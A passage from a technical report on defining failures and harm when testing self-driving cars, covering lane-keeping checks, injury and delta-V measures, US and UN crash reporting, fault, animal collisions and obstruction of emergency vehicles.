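Jahangirova and colleagues define a line crossing as any wheel touching any lane marking, except during a lane change. This exception is easy to apply in a simulator where the car has no reason to change lanes. On a public road, the tester has to decide whether the car was changing lanes or drifting. The turn signal is poor evidence, since a car can signal and still move over for no good reason.

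An exception is easier to check if it depends on something outside the car's own decisions, such as a siren, an obstacle, a destination beyond the kerb or a logged hardware fault. The exception should also limit how the car leaves the road. For example, a rule might let the car cross the right-hand edge line at less than 5 m/s if an emergency vehicle with its siren on is within 100 m and nobody is within 2 m of the car's path. These numbers are illustrative, but a tester could check each of them in a recording. Crossing the centre line to pass a parked van needs its own conditions.

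Swerves are harder to judge because the car may have caused the emergency. If a car approaches a crossing too fast and then drives onto the verge to avoid a pedestrian, leaving the road is its best remaining option, but the drive as a whole is still poor. An evaluator can permit the exit and still record a failure for the car's speed a few seconds earlier. Otherwise, the exception for emergency swerves would also excuse the driving that made the swerve necessary.

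Tests with broad exceptions miss failures. For example, if a test ignores everything inside junctions, a car can cut across the corner of a pavement there without penalty. A better test would suspend only the lane check in junctions, where there may be no lane markings, and keep the drivable-area check.

A car can also leave its lane deliberately without a good reason. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2021) describes an "aggression" setting in BeamNG.AI. At low values, such as 0.7, the car drives smoothly, while at 1.2 and above it may cut corners. BeamNG.AI has perfect information about the road, so it does not cut corners because it failed to detect the bend. Cutting corners still violates a requirement to stay in the lane. A developer would fix it by lowering the setting, whereas a network that misread the bend might need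 more training.

### Wrong maps and impossible roads

Most checks compare the car with a map, so an error in the map makes the verdict wrong. Suppose roadworks shift the example lane sideways by 1 m, but the map still shows its old position. A car that correctly follows the temporary markings has a cross-track error of 1 m and is 15 cm over the old line, so it fails the strictest test. If it instead ignored the markings and drove straight into the roadworks, its cross-track error would be zero. If nobody can correct the map, the tester should exclude that stretch and report it as untested, because counting it as a pass would understate the failure rate.

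Simulated roads avoid this problem because the program that draws the road also records its exact position. But a program searching for failures may produce roads that no car could follow. The SBFT competitions reject roads that cross themselves, turn too sharply or run off the map. In 2023, Biagiola and colleagues found that 46% to 48% of the roads from one entry, WOGAN, were invalid. Without the filter, WOGAN might have received credit for failures on invalid roads, which are not evidence of a fault in the self-driving system.

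Whether a bend is too sharp depends partly on speed. On dry tarmac with sideways grip of about 0.8 g, a car can take a bend of 30 m radius at up to roughly 55 km/h. The bend is easy at Dave-2's limit of 25 km/h and impossible at BeamNG.AI's limit of 70 km/h. The road is still valid for BeamNG.AI, because a driver can and should go slower than the limit here. A road is impossible only if the car could not follow it at any speed, for example if a turn is tighter than the car's turning circle. A filter that rejects bends that are only difficult would remove some of the most useful tests.

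### Faults that stay within the line

A car that is 0.7 m from the middle of its lane and drifting outwards at 1 m/s will touch the marking in 0.15 seconds. If it steers back before then, it passes every boundary test, even if it does this at every bend. The drivable-area check misses even more unsafe driving of this kind. *scenoRITA* (2021), which tests the driving software Apollo, notes that most earlier work used a single oracle, for either collisions or lane keeping. Such tests miss problems like driving between two lanes for too long. scenoRITA uses five oracles, which also cover traffic rules and comfort.

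Jahangirova and colleagues looked for measures that reveal poor driving before a car leaves its lane. They collected 126 measures from studies of human drivers and kept 26 that they could apply to a single simulated car. They then asked 63 people with driving licences to rate short videos of the car on a scale from very low to excellent.

The average distance from the centre of the lane matched the ratings best, with a correlation of −0.64. People gave lower ratings when the car was further out. The correlation was −0.54 for the number of line crossings and −0.47 for the greatest distance from the centre. Boundary tests depend on the greatest distance, so they use a weaker indicator of what people regarded as bad driving. On a hilly track with narrow bends, however, uneven braking matched the ratings more closely than any measure of position. These correlations are rough because the raters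 had only limited agreement with one another.

The team then tested whether the measures could expose faulty controllers. They made 100 altered versions of two steering networks, DAVE-2 and Chauffeur, for example by disturbing the networks' internal weights. Only 39 of the altered networks crashed or crossed a line, so the other 61 would have passed a test for only those events.

To detect the altered networks, the researchers set a limit for each measure based on how the original DAVE-2 drove. The simplest limit is the worst value the original network reached while driving well, so that network never sets off an alarm on the same data. Accepting a few false alarms allows tighter limits. The researchers tuned the limits on the DAVE-2 versions and tested them on Chauffeur. Combinations of two to seven measures detected 73% to 100% of the altered networks, with false alarms in 0% to 7% of cases.

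These results strongly support recording more than line crossings, but the limits detect whether a network drives differently from the original, not whether it drives safely. If the original weaves, the same weaving in another network will seem normal. The simulated car was also alone on the road and trained to stay in the centre. In traffic, a careful driver may move half a metre away from a lorry in the next lane, which would make the drive safer but raise the average distance from the centre.

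## Defining harm to people and other vehicles

Simulated tests usually treat any contact as harm. This check takes little compute and is repeatable, but it doesn't distinguish between collisions that would affect a person very differently.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind the parked van when the example car is 30 m away. The car is travelling at 72 km/h and can brake at 8 m/s². One controller starts braking after 0.27 seconds and hits the pedestrian at 10 km/h. Another starts after 0.64 seconds and hits the pedestrian at 40 km/h. A contact test records one pedestrian collision for each controller.

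In 2009, Erik Rosén and Ulrich Sander used German crash data to estimate the risk that an adult pedestrian dies when the front of a car hits them. The risk is 1 / (1 + e^(6.9 − 0.09*v*)), where *v* is the impact speed in km/h. It is about 0.25% at 10 km/h and 3.6% at 40 km/h, so braking about a third of a second later makes death 14 times as likely. Ten collisions at 10 km/h would cause fewer expected deaths (0.025) than one at 40 km/h (0.036), but a test that counts every contact as a failure would record ten failures for the slower collisions and one for the faster collision.

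The estimated risk of death at a given speed depends on the curve. Brian Tefft's 2013 analysis of US crashes from the 1990s, which included vans and light trucks, gives a risk of just over 10% at 40 km/h, about three times the German figure. Tefft also estimated that a 70-year-old pedestrian faces the same risk as a 30-year-old hit by a car going about 19 km/h faster. These curves are therefore better for comparing two controllers in the same scenarios than for predicting how many people either controller would kill.

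### Measuring injuries and impacts

Injury researchers use the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which rates each injury by its threat to life. A bruise is a 1 (minor), a broken thigh bone is usually a 3 (serious), and an injury that doctors currently cannot treat is a 6. Researchers often describe a person with several injuries by the highest rating. An injury with a low rating can still cause lasting disability.

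Guidance in ISO 26262 links its severity classes, which engineers use in hazard analysis, to this scale. A hazard is S1 if it has more than a 10% chance of causing an injury of AIS 1 or higher, S2 if it has more than a 10% chance of causing AIS 3 or higher, and S3 if it has more than a 10% chance of causing AIS 5 or higher. The classes describe the harm a type of event could cause, not what happened in a particular crash. They also depend on the choice of risk curve. If the risk of death is used to approximate the risk of AIS 5 and 6 injuries, the collision at 40 km/h is S3 on the US curve but not on the German one.

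Police officers in the US use a simpler scale called KABCO, which runs from K (killed) through A (incapacitating injury) down to O (no injury). An officer can assign a letter at the roadside, whereas AIS ratings require medical records.

In simulation, where there are no injuries to examine, testers can estimate harm from each vehicle's change in velocity, or delta-V, in a collision. If two vehicles move off together after the impact, each one's delta-V is the closing speed multiplied by the other vehicle's share of the total mass. When a 2,400 kg robotaxi hits a stationary 1,200 kg car at 36 km/h, the robotaxi's delta-V is 12 km/h and the car's is 24 km/h. A tester who recorded only the robotaxi's delta-V would miss the greater danger to the people in the other car.

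The robotaxi company Waymo uses the higher of the two values. It estimates that delta-V was below 1 mph in 41% of the crashes it reported to the US road safety agency, NHTSA, and notes that such crashes usually cause only dents and scratches. The figure rightly excludes crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. If an 1,800 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 40 km/h, the car slows by only about 1.6 km/h, or 1 mph. Judged by the car's delta-V, a collision that could kill someone would seem as minor as one that scratches a bumper. For pedestrians, a tester needs the impact speed instead.

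### Crash reporting in the United States

Companies report crashes in the US under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). The order defines a crash as a physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that results, or allegedly results, in damage, injury or death. It applies if the automated driving system (ADS) was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end, so a company is not exempt from reporting if its software handed over control a moment before the impact.

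A company must report an ADS crash within five days of learning about it if any of the following happens:

- someone dies or goes to hospital for treatment;
- any vehicle in the crash hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user;
- an airbag deploys in any of the vehicles;
- any of the vehicles needs towing.

Less serious crashes go into a monthly report only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, the ADS vehicle was the only vehicle involved, or it struck another vehicle or an object.

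Most of these criteria rely on events that a company can confirm within days, such as an ambulance journey or a call for a tow truck. They are rough measures of harm. For example, the hospital criterion includes precautionary trips but excludes someone who goes home with back pain.

In May 2026, NHTSA asked the White House budget office to approve three more years of reporting on the same terms (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026). NHTSA expects about 5,425 ADS crash reports a year, of which 2,810 would meet the five-day criteria. It declined to add near misses because reporting them would create extra work for companies. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

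The main gap is crashes in which another driver hits the ADS vehicle. AAMVA, the association of US motor vehicle administrators, objected that such a crash could go unreported even if the ADS failed to detect the approaching vehicle and get out of its way. NHTSA replied that it wanted to filter out minor crashes in which someone hits a stationary ADS vehicle, because they rarely lead to useful investigations. But the exemption also covers moving ADS vehicles. If a robotaxi brakes for no reason and the car behind causes $800 of damage to it, nobody has to report the crash, even though the robotaxi's mistake triggered it. A regulator with limited staff may accept missing such crashes, but a developer looking for faults has less reason to, since it already has the recordings.

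### Waymo's outcome classes

Waymo sorts the crashes it has reported under the order into overlapping classes. "Any-injury-reported" covers a crash that injures any road user, however slightly. Two other classes cover airbag deployment, one in any vehicle and the other in the Waymo vehicle. "Serious injury or worse" covers a crash in which police reported an injury rated A or K on the KABCO scale. This class includes deaths because a system that caused deaths but few nonfatal injuries would otherwise look safe.

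The injury rate depends heavily on which severity class is counted. For the same fleet, Waymo's rate per million miles is 0.67 for any reported injury and 0.01 for serious injury or worse. The any-injury class includes the most events, but it also depends most on what people say about their injuries and how companies record it. For example, Waymo (2025) explains in its release notes that it had relied on a single severity field in the crash reports, then began reading the reports by hand and adding injuries of unknown severity.

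Airbag deployment is a measure of harm that needs no medical judgement and doesn't depend on whether anyone is in the car. Robotaxis often drive empty between passengers, so the same crash may injure two people on one trip and nobody on the next, but the airbags deploy both times. However, deployment is a poor measure of harm to pedestrians, because hitting a person barely slows the car.

The following table applies three definitions to some invented events.

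| What the robotaxi does | Contact test | US order | Waymo's any-injury class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits a pedestrian at 10 km/h, causing a bruise | Fails | Report within five days | Counts |
| Waits at a red light and is hit from behind, with $600 of damage and no injuries | Fails | No report | Does not count |
| Scrapes a bollard, causing $300 of damage | Fails | Monthly report | Does not count |
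| Brakes for no reason, so the next car swerves into another and its driver goes to hospital | Passes | Report within five days if the braking allegedly contributed | Does not count |
| Brakes so hard that a passenger hits their head, without touching anything outside | Passes | No report | Does not count |

The contact test fails the robotaxi that was waiting at a red light but passes the two that braked badly and hurt someone.

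### Reportable occurrences under the UN rules

The UN rules cover crashes and also require manufacturers to report certain system failures, failures to meet the driving requirements, and cases where the ADS did not reach a mitigated risk condition when it needed to. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs sets thresholds for the most serious events, called "critical occurrences".

A collision counts as a critical occurrence, but not automatically as a breach of the driving requirements. One proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would remove collisions from the guidance's list of breaches, because the requirements do not mention collisions and manufacturers must report them anyway. Keeping the two categories separate makes sense because a manufacturer can then report a collision promptly, before anyone has decided whether the vehicle drove badly.

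The category for mitigated risk conditions has a larger gap. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the engineering standards body SAE pointed out in April 2026 that the rules do not require a report when a vehicle stops in an unsafe place. They also do not require one when the vehicle comes into conflict with other traffic on its way to the stop. The regulation does not define an unsafe place to stop. A car that stops just beyond a blind bend has therefore reached its mitigated risk condition, and its manufacturer need not report the stop unless something else happens.

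Other categories depend on the manufacturer's judgement. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed counting a performance problem as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity shows one. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) includes a proposal to report any hardware failure that compromises the ADS's ability to do the whole driving task. An earlier draft mentioned only actuators, the parts that move the steering or brakes. The newer wording would cover a failed camera, but someone must still decide whether the remaining cameras are enough.

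In October 2026, the European Commission proposed objective, measurable criteria for the classes of occurrence, including delta-V (change in velocity) thresholds for every type of vehicle the rules cover, according to GlobalAutoRegs. For cars, an obvious candidate is the existing trigger threshold for event data recorders, which save data from the moments around a crash. This is usually a change in velocity of 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. The rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, define a recordable event as one that reaches a trigger threshold or sets off a restraint such as an airbag.

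A delta-V threshold is harder to set for heavy vehicles. The European Commission's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) notes that the recorder regulation for buses and heavier lorries has no representative threshold, and would let manufacturers choose their own trigger without obliging them to have one. The 8 km/h trigger used for cars would not work for a bus. If a 12-tonne bus hits a stationary 1,200 kg car at 36 km/h, the bus slows by about 3 km/h, too little to reach the trigger, while the car speeds up by about 33 km/h, which could badly injure the people in it. The threshold for a bus should be much lower, or apply to the other vehicle's change in speed.

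Measurable criteria also need precise definitions. The United Kingdom reported in October that the current texts leave some units and calculations undefined, and that two reporting templates divide the vehicle into damage areas in conflicting ways. It also questioned how the delta-V criterion applies to the lightest vehicles.

### Fault and causation

None of these measures shows whether the ADS was responsible. Waymo counts collisions regardless of who was to blame, and does not publish fault because it considers that a legal question. Its totals include crashes in which another driver hit a Waymo that had stopped in the road. Counting every collision prevents a company from leaving out its own failures by blaming someone else. But the total also includes other people's mistakes, so it could rise because the software got worse or because the fleet moved to a city with more careless drivers.

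The benchmark in *When the Score Becomes the Target* counts only at-fault collisions. This excludes crashes in which the self-driving car is hit while waiting at a red light, but it can also exclude real failures. Courts and insurers usually blame the driver behind in a rear-end crash, so a car that often brakes for shadows could be hit repeatedly without any of those crashes being counted. Legal fault also depends on rules that differ between countries, and a simulator has to use a cruder rule, such as blaming whichever vehicle's front made contact.

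A root-cause analysis looks for the events and design decisions that led to a collision. An SAE proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would require a manufacturer seeking UN approval to analyse any collision involving the ADS in its real-world testing or in the confirmatory tests. If the ADS played a role, the manufacturer would have to show before approval that it had dealt with the causes. After approval, collisions would go through the normal reporting process, which would take account of the law of the country where they happened.

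This approach could identify the car that brakes for shadows, which the at-fault count misses. However, it takes time and expertise, and the manufacturer does much of the analysis of its own product. It also explains crashes without giving a rate, so a reader could learn why five crashes happened without knowing whether five is a lot.

End-to-end networks make the analysis harder because an investigator may have nothing to inspect between the camera image and a late braking command. Japan's October 2026 paper on end-to-end systems, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists root-cause analysis and reproducing the behaviour as difficulties for accident investigators. An investigator can still rerun the scene with changes, such as better light or a pedestrian in different clothes, which can help show which conditions affect whether the network brakes in time, but not why they do.

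It seems best to record every collision, label the ADS's role separately, and analyze the severe collisions fully. The label should depend on whether the ADS could have prevented the collision or made it less severe by driving differently. Judging this requires a model of how a good driver would have reacted. A yes-or-no label for fault might not distinguish between the two controllers that hit the pedestrian at 10 and 40 km/h, since a court might well blame the pedestrian in both cases.

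### Harm without a collision

Passengers can be hurt even when their vehicle hits nothing. The US order defines a crash by an impact with another road user or property, so it does not cover a passenger whose head hits the seat in front during an emergency stop. In a driverless bus, which the UN rules also cover, a standing passenger could fall during braking that someone wearing a seat belt in a car would hardly notice. A tester can record the vehicle's acceleration and whether people are seated and belted, but cannot simply ban hard braking, because a passenger's sprained neck is acceptable if the braking avoids hitting a child. Hard braking is a failure when there is no sufficient reason for it, or when the car approached a foreseeable danger too fast.

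A self-driving vehicle can also cause a crash between other drivers. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an SUV that tried to drive around a Waymo on a freeway and collided with a pickup truck in the next lane. The truck broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two of its passengers complained of back pain but declined to go to hospital.

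The US order covers crashes in which nothing touched the ADS vehicle if that vehicle contributed, or allegedly contributed, through its steering, braking, acceleration or other driving. Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out all crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, because police databases do not list untouched vehicles and including them for Waymo alone would make the comparison unfair. This reason is sound for the comparison, but it does not justify omitting these crashes from a list of the vehicle's failures.

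Simulators could detect these crashes by checking for contact between any two road users, not just contact with the ADS vehicle. Testers would then need to show that the ADS contributed, for example by rerunning the scenario with the ADS vehicle removed or driving smoothly. If the other two vehicles no longer collide, its behaviour made a difference. This does not prove that the behaviour was wrong, since a car that stops correctly for a pedestrian can also prompt an impatient driver to swerve. The result also depends on how realistically the simulated drivers react. If they follow a fixed path, they will never swerve, and the simulation will produce no induced crashes.

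### Harm after the first impact

The crash that Koopman and Widen describe happened in San Francisco on the evening of 2 October 2023, when a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian. The woman had entered a crosswalk against the signal. A Nissan hit her first, and its driver fled. The Cruise car also hit her, then pulled forward about 20 feet (6 m) with her underneath.

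Cruise (2024) filed a report with California's utilities commission in which the law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated how the company dealt with regulators afterwards. The police had concluded that the Nissan driver was "most at fault", and cited both that driver and the pedestrian for traffic violations. A count of at-fault collisions could therefore have included none for Cruise.

The pull forward was nevertheless a failure of the ADS. According to Cruise, the software mistook the frontal collision for a side impact. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) traces the defect to the collision detection subsystem, which could make the car pull over when it should have stayed still. NHTSA records that this could happen after a collision with a pedestrian lying low in the car's path, and that the recall affected 950 vehicles. The defect would be just as serious if the car could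 not have avoided hitting the woman.

Cruise staff were also slower to recognize the dragging because they focused on who was at fault. Within minutes, Cruise had a 14-second video that showed the Nissan hitting the woman but ended before the Cruise car pulled forward. Senior staff focused on correcting news stories that blamed their car for the first collision. In the early hours of 3 October, the communications team drafted a statement that the car had stopped immediately after hitting her. At 6:28 that morning, staff received a 45-second video that showed the dragging.

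Many simulated tests end the run at the first contact, so a controller that stops safely after a collision gets the same result as one that drives on over the person. The simulator should continue until every vehicle has been stationary for some time, and it needs a realistic model of where a person's body goes after an impact.

The evaluator should also score each stage of a crash separately. Waymo rates a crash by the worst injury anyone suffers in the whole sequence, which would correctly place the Cruise crash among those with serious injuries. But a single rating cannot show how much of the harm came from the Nissan, the second impact or the dragging. Doctors may also be unable to separate these harms afterwards. California's Department of Motor Vehicles could say only that the pullover had increased the risk of further injury and might have caused some.

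The Cruise car was also trying to get out of traffic after a crash, which safety rules normally encourage. A test that checked only whether the car reached a safe stop might have passed it. A better test would fail a car if, after possible contact with a person, it moves more than 10 cm before the ADS or a remote operator has confirmed that nobody is under it or touching it. The 10 cm limit is illustrative and allows for the car settling on its suspension. The test would need exceptions, such as for a car stopped on a railway crossing with a train approaching. It should also apply when the software is unsure what the car hit, because the Cruise car misjudged the collision that should have kept it still.

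## Defining harm to property, animals and surroundings

*Mind the Gap!* also counts harm to "the environment" as a failure. In safety requirements, this can mean either the vehicle's physical surroundings, such as kerbs, poles and buildings, or the natural environment, such as soil, water and wildlife.

Researchers who test self-driving cars almost always use "environment" to mean the physical surroundings. Stocco and colleagues (2020) and Naziri and Stocco (2025) checked for contact with objects but did not measure pollution. UL 4600 lists damage to property and damage to the environment separately, which suggests that it also covers the natural environment. A car that hits a pole could cause both kinds of damage if coolant from its battery leaks into a drain. A tester could count damage to the natural environment by looking for events such as a punctured battery casing or wheels on a protected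 verge. Emissions are harder to treat as a failure because they build up over every trip.

### Kerbs, poles, debris and bushes

Careful drivers touch some objects on purpose. A tyre may brush the kerb when a car parks, and on a busy road, driving over a plastic bag is safer than braking hard for it. A failure condition therefore has to state which contacts are acceptable for each kind of object, rather than forbid all contact. The limits below are illustrative.

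| Object | Contact that could pass | Contact that should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Kerb | A tyre brushes it below 5 km/h while the car parks | A wheel mounts it without a permitted reason |
| Pole, wall or parked car | None | Any contact, graded by impact speed |
| Loose debris | The car drives over something light and soft | A wheel or the underside hits something hard that the car had time to avoid |
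| Bush | Overhanging leaves brush the side at low speed | The front of the car enters the bush, which could hide a wall or a person |
| Cable, barrier tape or fire hose | None | Any contact |

Impact speed is a better measure of a failure's severity than repair cost. A scrape at 5 km/h might cost $300 to repair on an old van and $3,000 on a sports car, even though the self-driving car drove equally badly in both cases.

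For debris, a simulator also needs to check where the car would touch it. Suppose a piece of wood 10 cm high and 60 cm wide lies in the road. If the example car has 15 cm of ground clearance and 1.3 m between the inner edges of its tyres, it can pass over the wood without touching it, as long as the car's centre stays within 35 cm of the middle of the wood. A simulator that checks only whether the two outlines overlap from above would record a collision.

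A car's sensors may not detect how hard an object is, since an empty cardboard box looks the same as one full of tools. A reasonable requirement is that the car treat an unknown object as hard whenever it can slow down or change lanes without endangering anyone. The tester should then judge the car's decision by what its sensors could have detected. Otherwise, a car that drives straight at every box would pass whenever the box was empty.

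Contact with a soft object can still be harmful. Koopman and Widen describe robotaxis that dragged fallen power lines and emergency tape down the street. A live cable can kill, but it barely slows a car, so a check based on impact force could miss the contact.

They also mention a robotaxi that drove through a construction zone and got stuck in wet concrete. It damaged the road surface without hitting any object, so a tester would have to mark the concrete as a closed area. Closed roads are a wider problem. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled thousands of its cars because some had driven fast through roadworks, and that it stopped running them on freeways.

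### What a simulator's object list decides

In a game engine, scenery designers choose whether each object has a collision shape. A bush with a collision shape stops the car like a wall, but if the bush has none, the car drives through it and the simulator records no collision. Designers may make this choice for appearance or computing speed, without considering safety requirements.

The scoring program for version 2.0 of CARLA's public leaderboard multiplies a car's score by 0.50 for each collision with a pedestrian, 0.60 for each collision with a vehicle and 0.65 for each collision with a static object. Knocking over a bollard therefore lowers the score as much as driving into a shop front. The program gives no collision penalty for touching a pavement, which Naziri and Stocco count as a collision.

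None of CARLA's three categories fits an animal. Hitting a deer counts as hitting a person if the tester adapted the deer from a pedestrian model, or as hitting an object such as a bin if the tester added it as scenery. In a simulator with no animals, every controller records zero animal collisions. Testers should therefore publish the list of objects along with the collision rate, and state which objects have collision shapes.

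### Animals in the UN rules

In May 2026, Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with how AI affects animals, proposed including animals in the UN definition of "other road user". UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reproduces the minutes of the discussion. Other experts noted that the draft already listed animal behaviours in an annex, in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. Some called the definition critical and asked, for example, whether an ADS should have to respond to insects.

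The proposal is not redundant, because the definition affects whose safety counts, while the existing list gives manufacturers situations to prepare for. A deer in the road belongs in the tests even if its own safety does not count, because hitting it can kill the people in the car. EU rules published on EUR-Lex require manufacturers to show that their system is free of unreasonable safety risks to "vehicle occupants and other road users". If animals are not road users, that wording does not cover the risk to the deer.

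Regulators could answer the objection about insects by requiring a response only to animals above a certain height, since the car could not detect smaller ones in time. At 72 km/h, the example car needs about 35 m to stop, assuming it reacts in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s². If its lidar beams are 0.2 degrees apart, they are about 12 cm apart at that distance. About two beams would hit a cat 25 cm tall, but a beetle would usually fall between them.

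The experts postponed the question until a July meeting in Brussels, and the UN forum voted on the rules in June without the change. The July meeting had three proposals to add animals to the guidance that accompanies the rules:

- One would interpret "other road user" as including "sentient entities" that cannot be expected to respond predictably to traffic rules or vehicle signals, such as children and animals (UNECE).
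- Another would add animals and children to the examples of safety-relevant objects, including when they are under the vehicle (UNECE).
- The last would add animals to the examples of what an ADS may encounter in driving situations and test scenarios (UNECE).

The meeting accepted many changes to the guidance, but the summary on GlobalAutoRegs does not mention animals, so it is unclear whether these proposals were among them. According to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the forum was due to consider the revised guidance in November 2026 and could adopt it in March 2027. Even if the guidance includes animals, the regulation's definition would stay the same, because the guidance only helps people interpret the regulation.

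Grouping children with animals makes sense for predicting movement, because either may run into the road without warning. But the grouping does not determine how much danger to people is acceptable to avoid hitting one. With a lorry close behind, a car should still brake as hard as it can for a child, but probably not for a squirrel.

A failure condition therefore needs to distinguish between classes of animal. For deer, horses and cattle, the car could brake as it would for another vehicle, since hitting them endangers its occupants. For dogs and cats, it could brake hard if the traffic behind allows, and leave its lane only if the next one is clear. For squirrels and small birds, slowing down gently might be enough. Any such list will look arbitrary in borderline cases. For example, Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988 requires drivers to stop after injuring a dog, horse, cow, donkey, mule,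 sheep, pig or goat, but not a cat.

### Robotaxis that have killed animals

In spring 2026, an Avride self-driving car killed a duck near a park lake in Austin, Texas. Landymore (2026) reports in *Self-Driving Car Runs Down Mother Duck Taking Care of Her Eggs* that a resident said the car neither slowed down beforehand nor stopped afterwards. The resident also said the car had run a stop sign, but Avride found no evidence of this in the vehicle's data.

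The Machine Record's *Mueller resident says an Avride self-driving car ran over and killed*, an entry in an incident registry, describes more of the company's response. Avride confirmed that the car was in autonomous mode with a safety operator at the wheel. It replayed the scene several times in simulation, considered improvements to its technology and stopped using certain streets around the lake. Avoiding those streets protects the ducks there but not ducks elsewhere. The response also did not settle whether the drive counted as a failure. An evaluator could record hitting the duck and driving on as two possible failures, because a car that does not detect hitting an animal might also fail to detect hitting something more important.

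Waymo cars killed a small dog in San Francisco in 2023 and a well-known neighbourhood cat there in 2025. The company filed a collision report with California's Department of Motor Vehicles after the dog's death. Waymo said the cat had darted under the car as it was pulling away. The proposed UN wording about animals under the vehicle would cover that situation, which a forward-facing collision test would miss.

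NHTSA's data list "animal" among the things a vehicle can hit, alongside other vehicles, poles and trees, but US crash reporting does not treat harm to an animal as a separate kind of injury. Under NHTSA's crash-reporting order, a crash must involve an impact with another road user or property. A pet may count as its owner's property, but a wild duck has no owner, so it is less clear that killing one meets the definition.

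The lack of a common count also makes it hard to compare companies. *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars 'pet destroyers'* (Price, 2026) reports that Musk made the accusation while promoting an update to help Tesla's robotaxis detect animals at night. A few well-publicised deaths are not enough to compare the two fleets, which would require the number of animals each hits per mile on similar roads. Comparison with human drivers would be harder still because few people report hitting a squirrel.

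### Blocking emergency services

A stationary vehicle can do more harm than one that scrapes a pole. Koopman and Widen note that the robotaxis that delayed emergency crews in San Francisco also distracted people who should have been dealing with the emergency. In another incident they describe, a robotaxi entered a junction on a green light and collided with a fire engine that was crossing on red with its siren and lights on, injuring a passenger. If the fire engine had braked in time, the robotaxi would have passed a test based on contact, even though it had failed to give way.

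On 8 July 2026, the head of NHTSA said that companies must quickly address a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars interfering with emergency responders (Claims Journal, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, 2026). Vehicles had driven into emergency scenes and blocked ambulances, and the agency wanted solutions from developers by the end of the month (Popa, *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*, 2026). The US transport department said that a vehicle that "cannot safely interact with first responders is a danger to the general public" (Law360, *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*). The department thus treats interference as a safety problem without requiring proof that a particular delay injured someone.

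The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg a week later that NHTSA would meet developers in the coming weeks. He pointed out that emergency crews do not bring extra people to move a stranded car. Claims Journal, which republished the interview, reports that NHTSA also plans binding requirements for how self-driving vehicles behave, with tests to measure performance. NHTSA hopes to finish them before President Trump's term ends.

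On 31 July, NHTSA asked for comments on new voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on emergency responders, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027 and may be extended. Developers had about three weeks to propose solutions, but the agency will take much longer to define what counts as a solution.

The UN rules are at a similar stage. In April 2026, the United Kingdom proposed guidance on how an ADS should respond to police and other "road safety agents", who might tell it to pull over, give way or move out of the way. GlobalAutoRegs notes that manufacturers could rely on remote staff or let the officer drive. Priority vehicles and road safety agents are also listed for the next phase of drafting, due by January 2029.

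That phase will also consider where vehicles stop after a problem, but the agreed work covers only stopping places that may have contributed to a collision. Unless the drafters widen this work, the rules could still treat it as a success when a car stops in front of a fire station without causing a collision.

### Measuring delay as a failure

A tester can measure delay in a simulator by running the same scene with different drivers. Suppose a fire engine needs 20 seconds to travel down a street with no other traffic. If a careful driver is in its way and pulls over, the trip takes 25 seconds. If a robotaxi is in its way and stops in the wrong place, the trip takes 75 seconds, so the robotaxi has caused 50 seconds of avoidable delay. The careful driver is a fairer baseline than the empty street because any car on the road may cause some delay.

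The limit on delay should be short because, for someone in cardiac arrest, the chance of survival falls by roughly 7% to 10% for each minute without CPR or defibrillation. Most emergency calls are less urgent, but the robotaxi cannot detect how urgent a call is, so it makes sense to score the delay rather than the patient's outcome.

Nobody can rerun the scene on a real road, so the test has to use something that can be measured directly from a recording. One option is the width left for other vehicles. Suppose the example car stops beside the parked van, on a road with two 3.5 m lanes. If it stops a metre from the van, it leaves only 3 m, about the width of a fire engine with its mirrors. Stopping 30 cm from the van would leave 3.7 m, and driving past the van and pulling in close to the kerb would leave about 5 m. The car could be counted as failing if it doesn't leave at least 3.5 m within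 10 seconds after an emergency vehicle with its siren on comes within 100 m. The test would need an exception for a car boxed in by other traffic.

Entering an emergency scene should count as a failure immediately, unless a responder has directed the car there. If the car then needs help to leave, the tester can record how much of the responders' time this takes. For example, if two firefighters spend four minutes moving the car, the tester would record eight person-minutes. The recorded time should include any time responders spend waiting for the company's remote staff to answer, and in one test, nobody should answer.

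Existing benchmarks penalise some obstruction. CARLA's leaderboard ends a run when a car has been blocked for 180 seconds, but that limit would let it hold up an ambulance for almost three minutes. Version 2.0 also multiplies the score by 0.70 if the car fails to yield to an emergency vehicle behind it, which is a milder penalty than the 0.65 multiplier for hitting a static object such as a bin.

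The number of incidents across a fleet also depends on how often the cars meet emergency crews. Koopman and Widen report that 11 of the San Francisco fire department's 74 incidents happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with some of the most frequent emergency calls in the country. Dividing incidents by encounters with emergency vehicles would show whether the cars drove worse there or just had more encounters. The total still matters to residents, because even a low failure rate per encounter can cause many delays where emergency calls are frequent.

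## Detecting danger before a collision

Suppose the pedestrian beside the parked van steps back onto the kerb just in time, and the car passes 20 cm away at 72 km/h without braking. A test that checks only for collisions would record a pass, and a developer who relies on it may not notice the mistake until it injures someone.

### Why counting collisions is not enough

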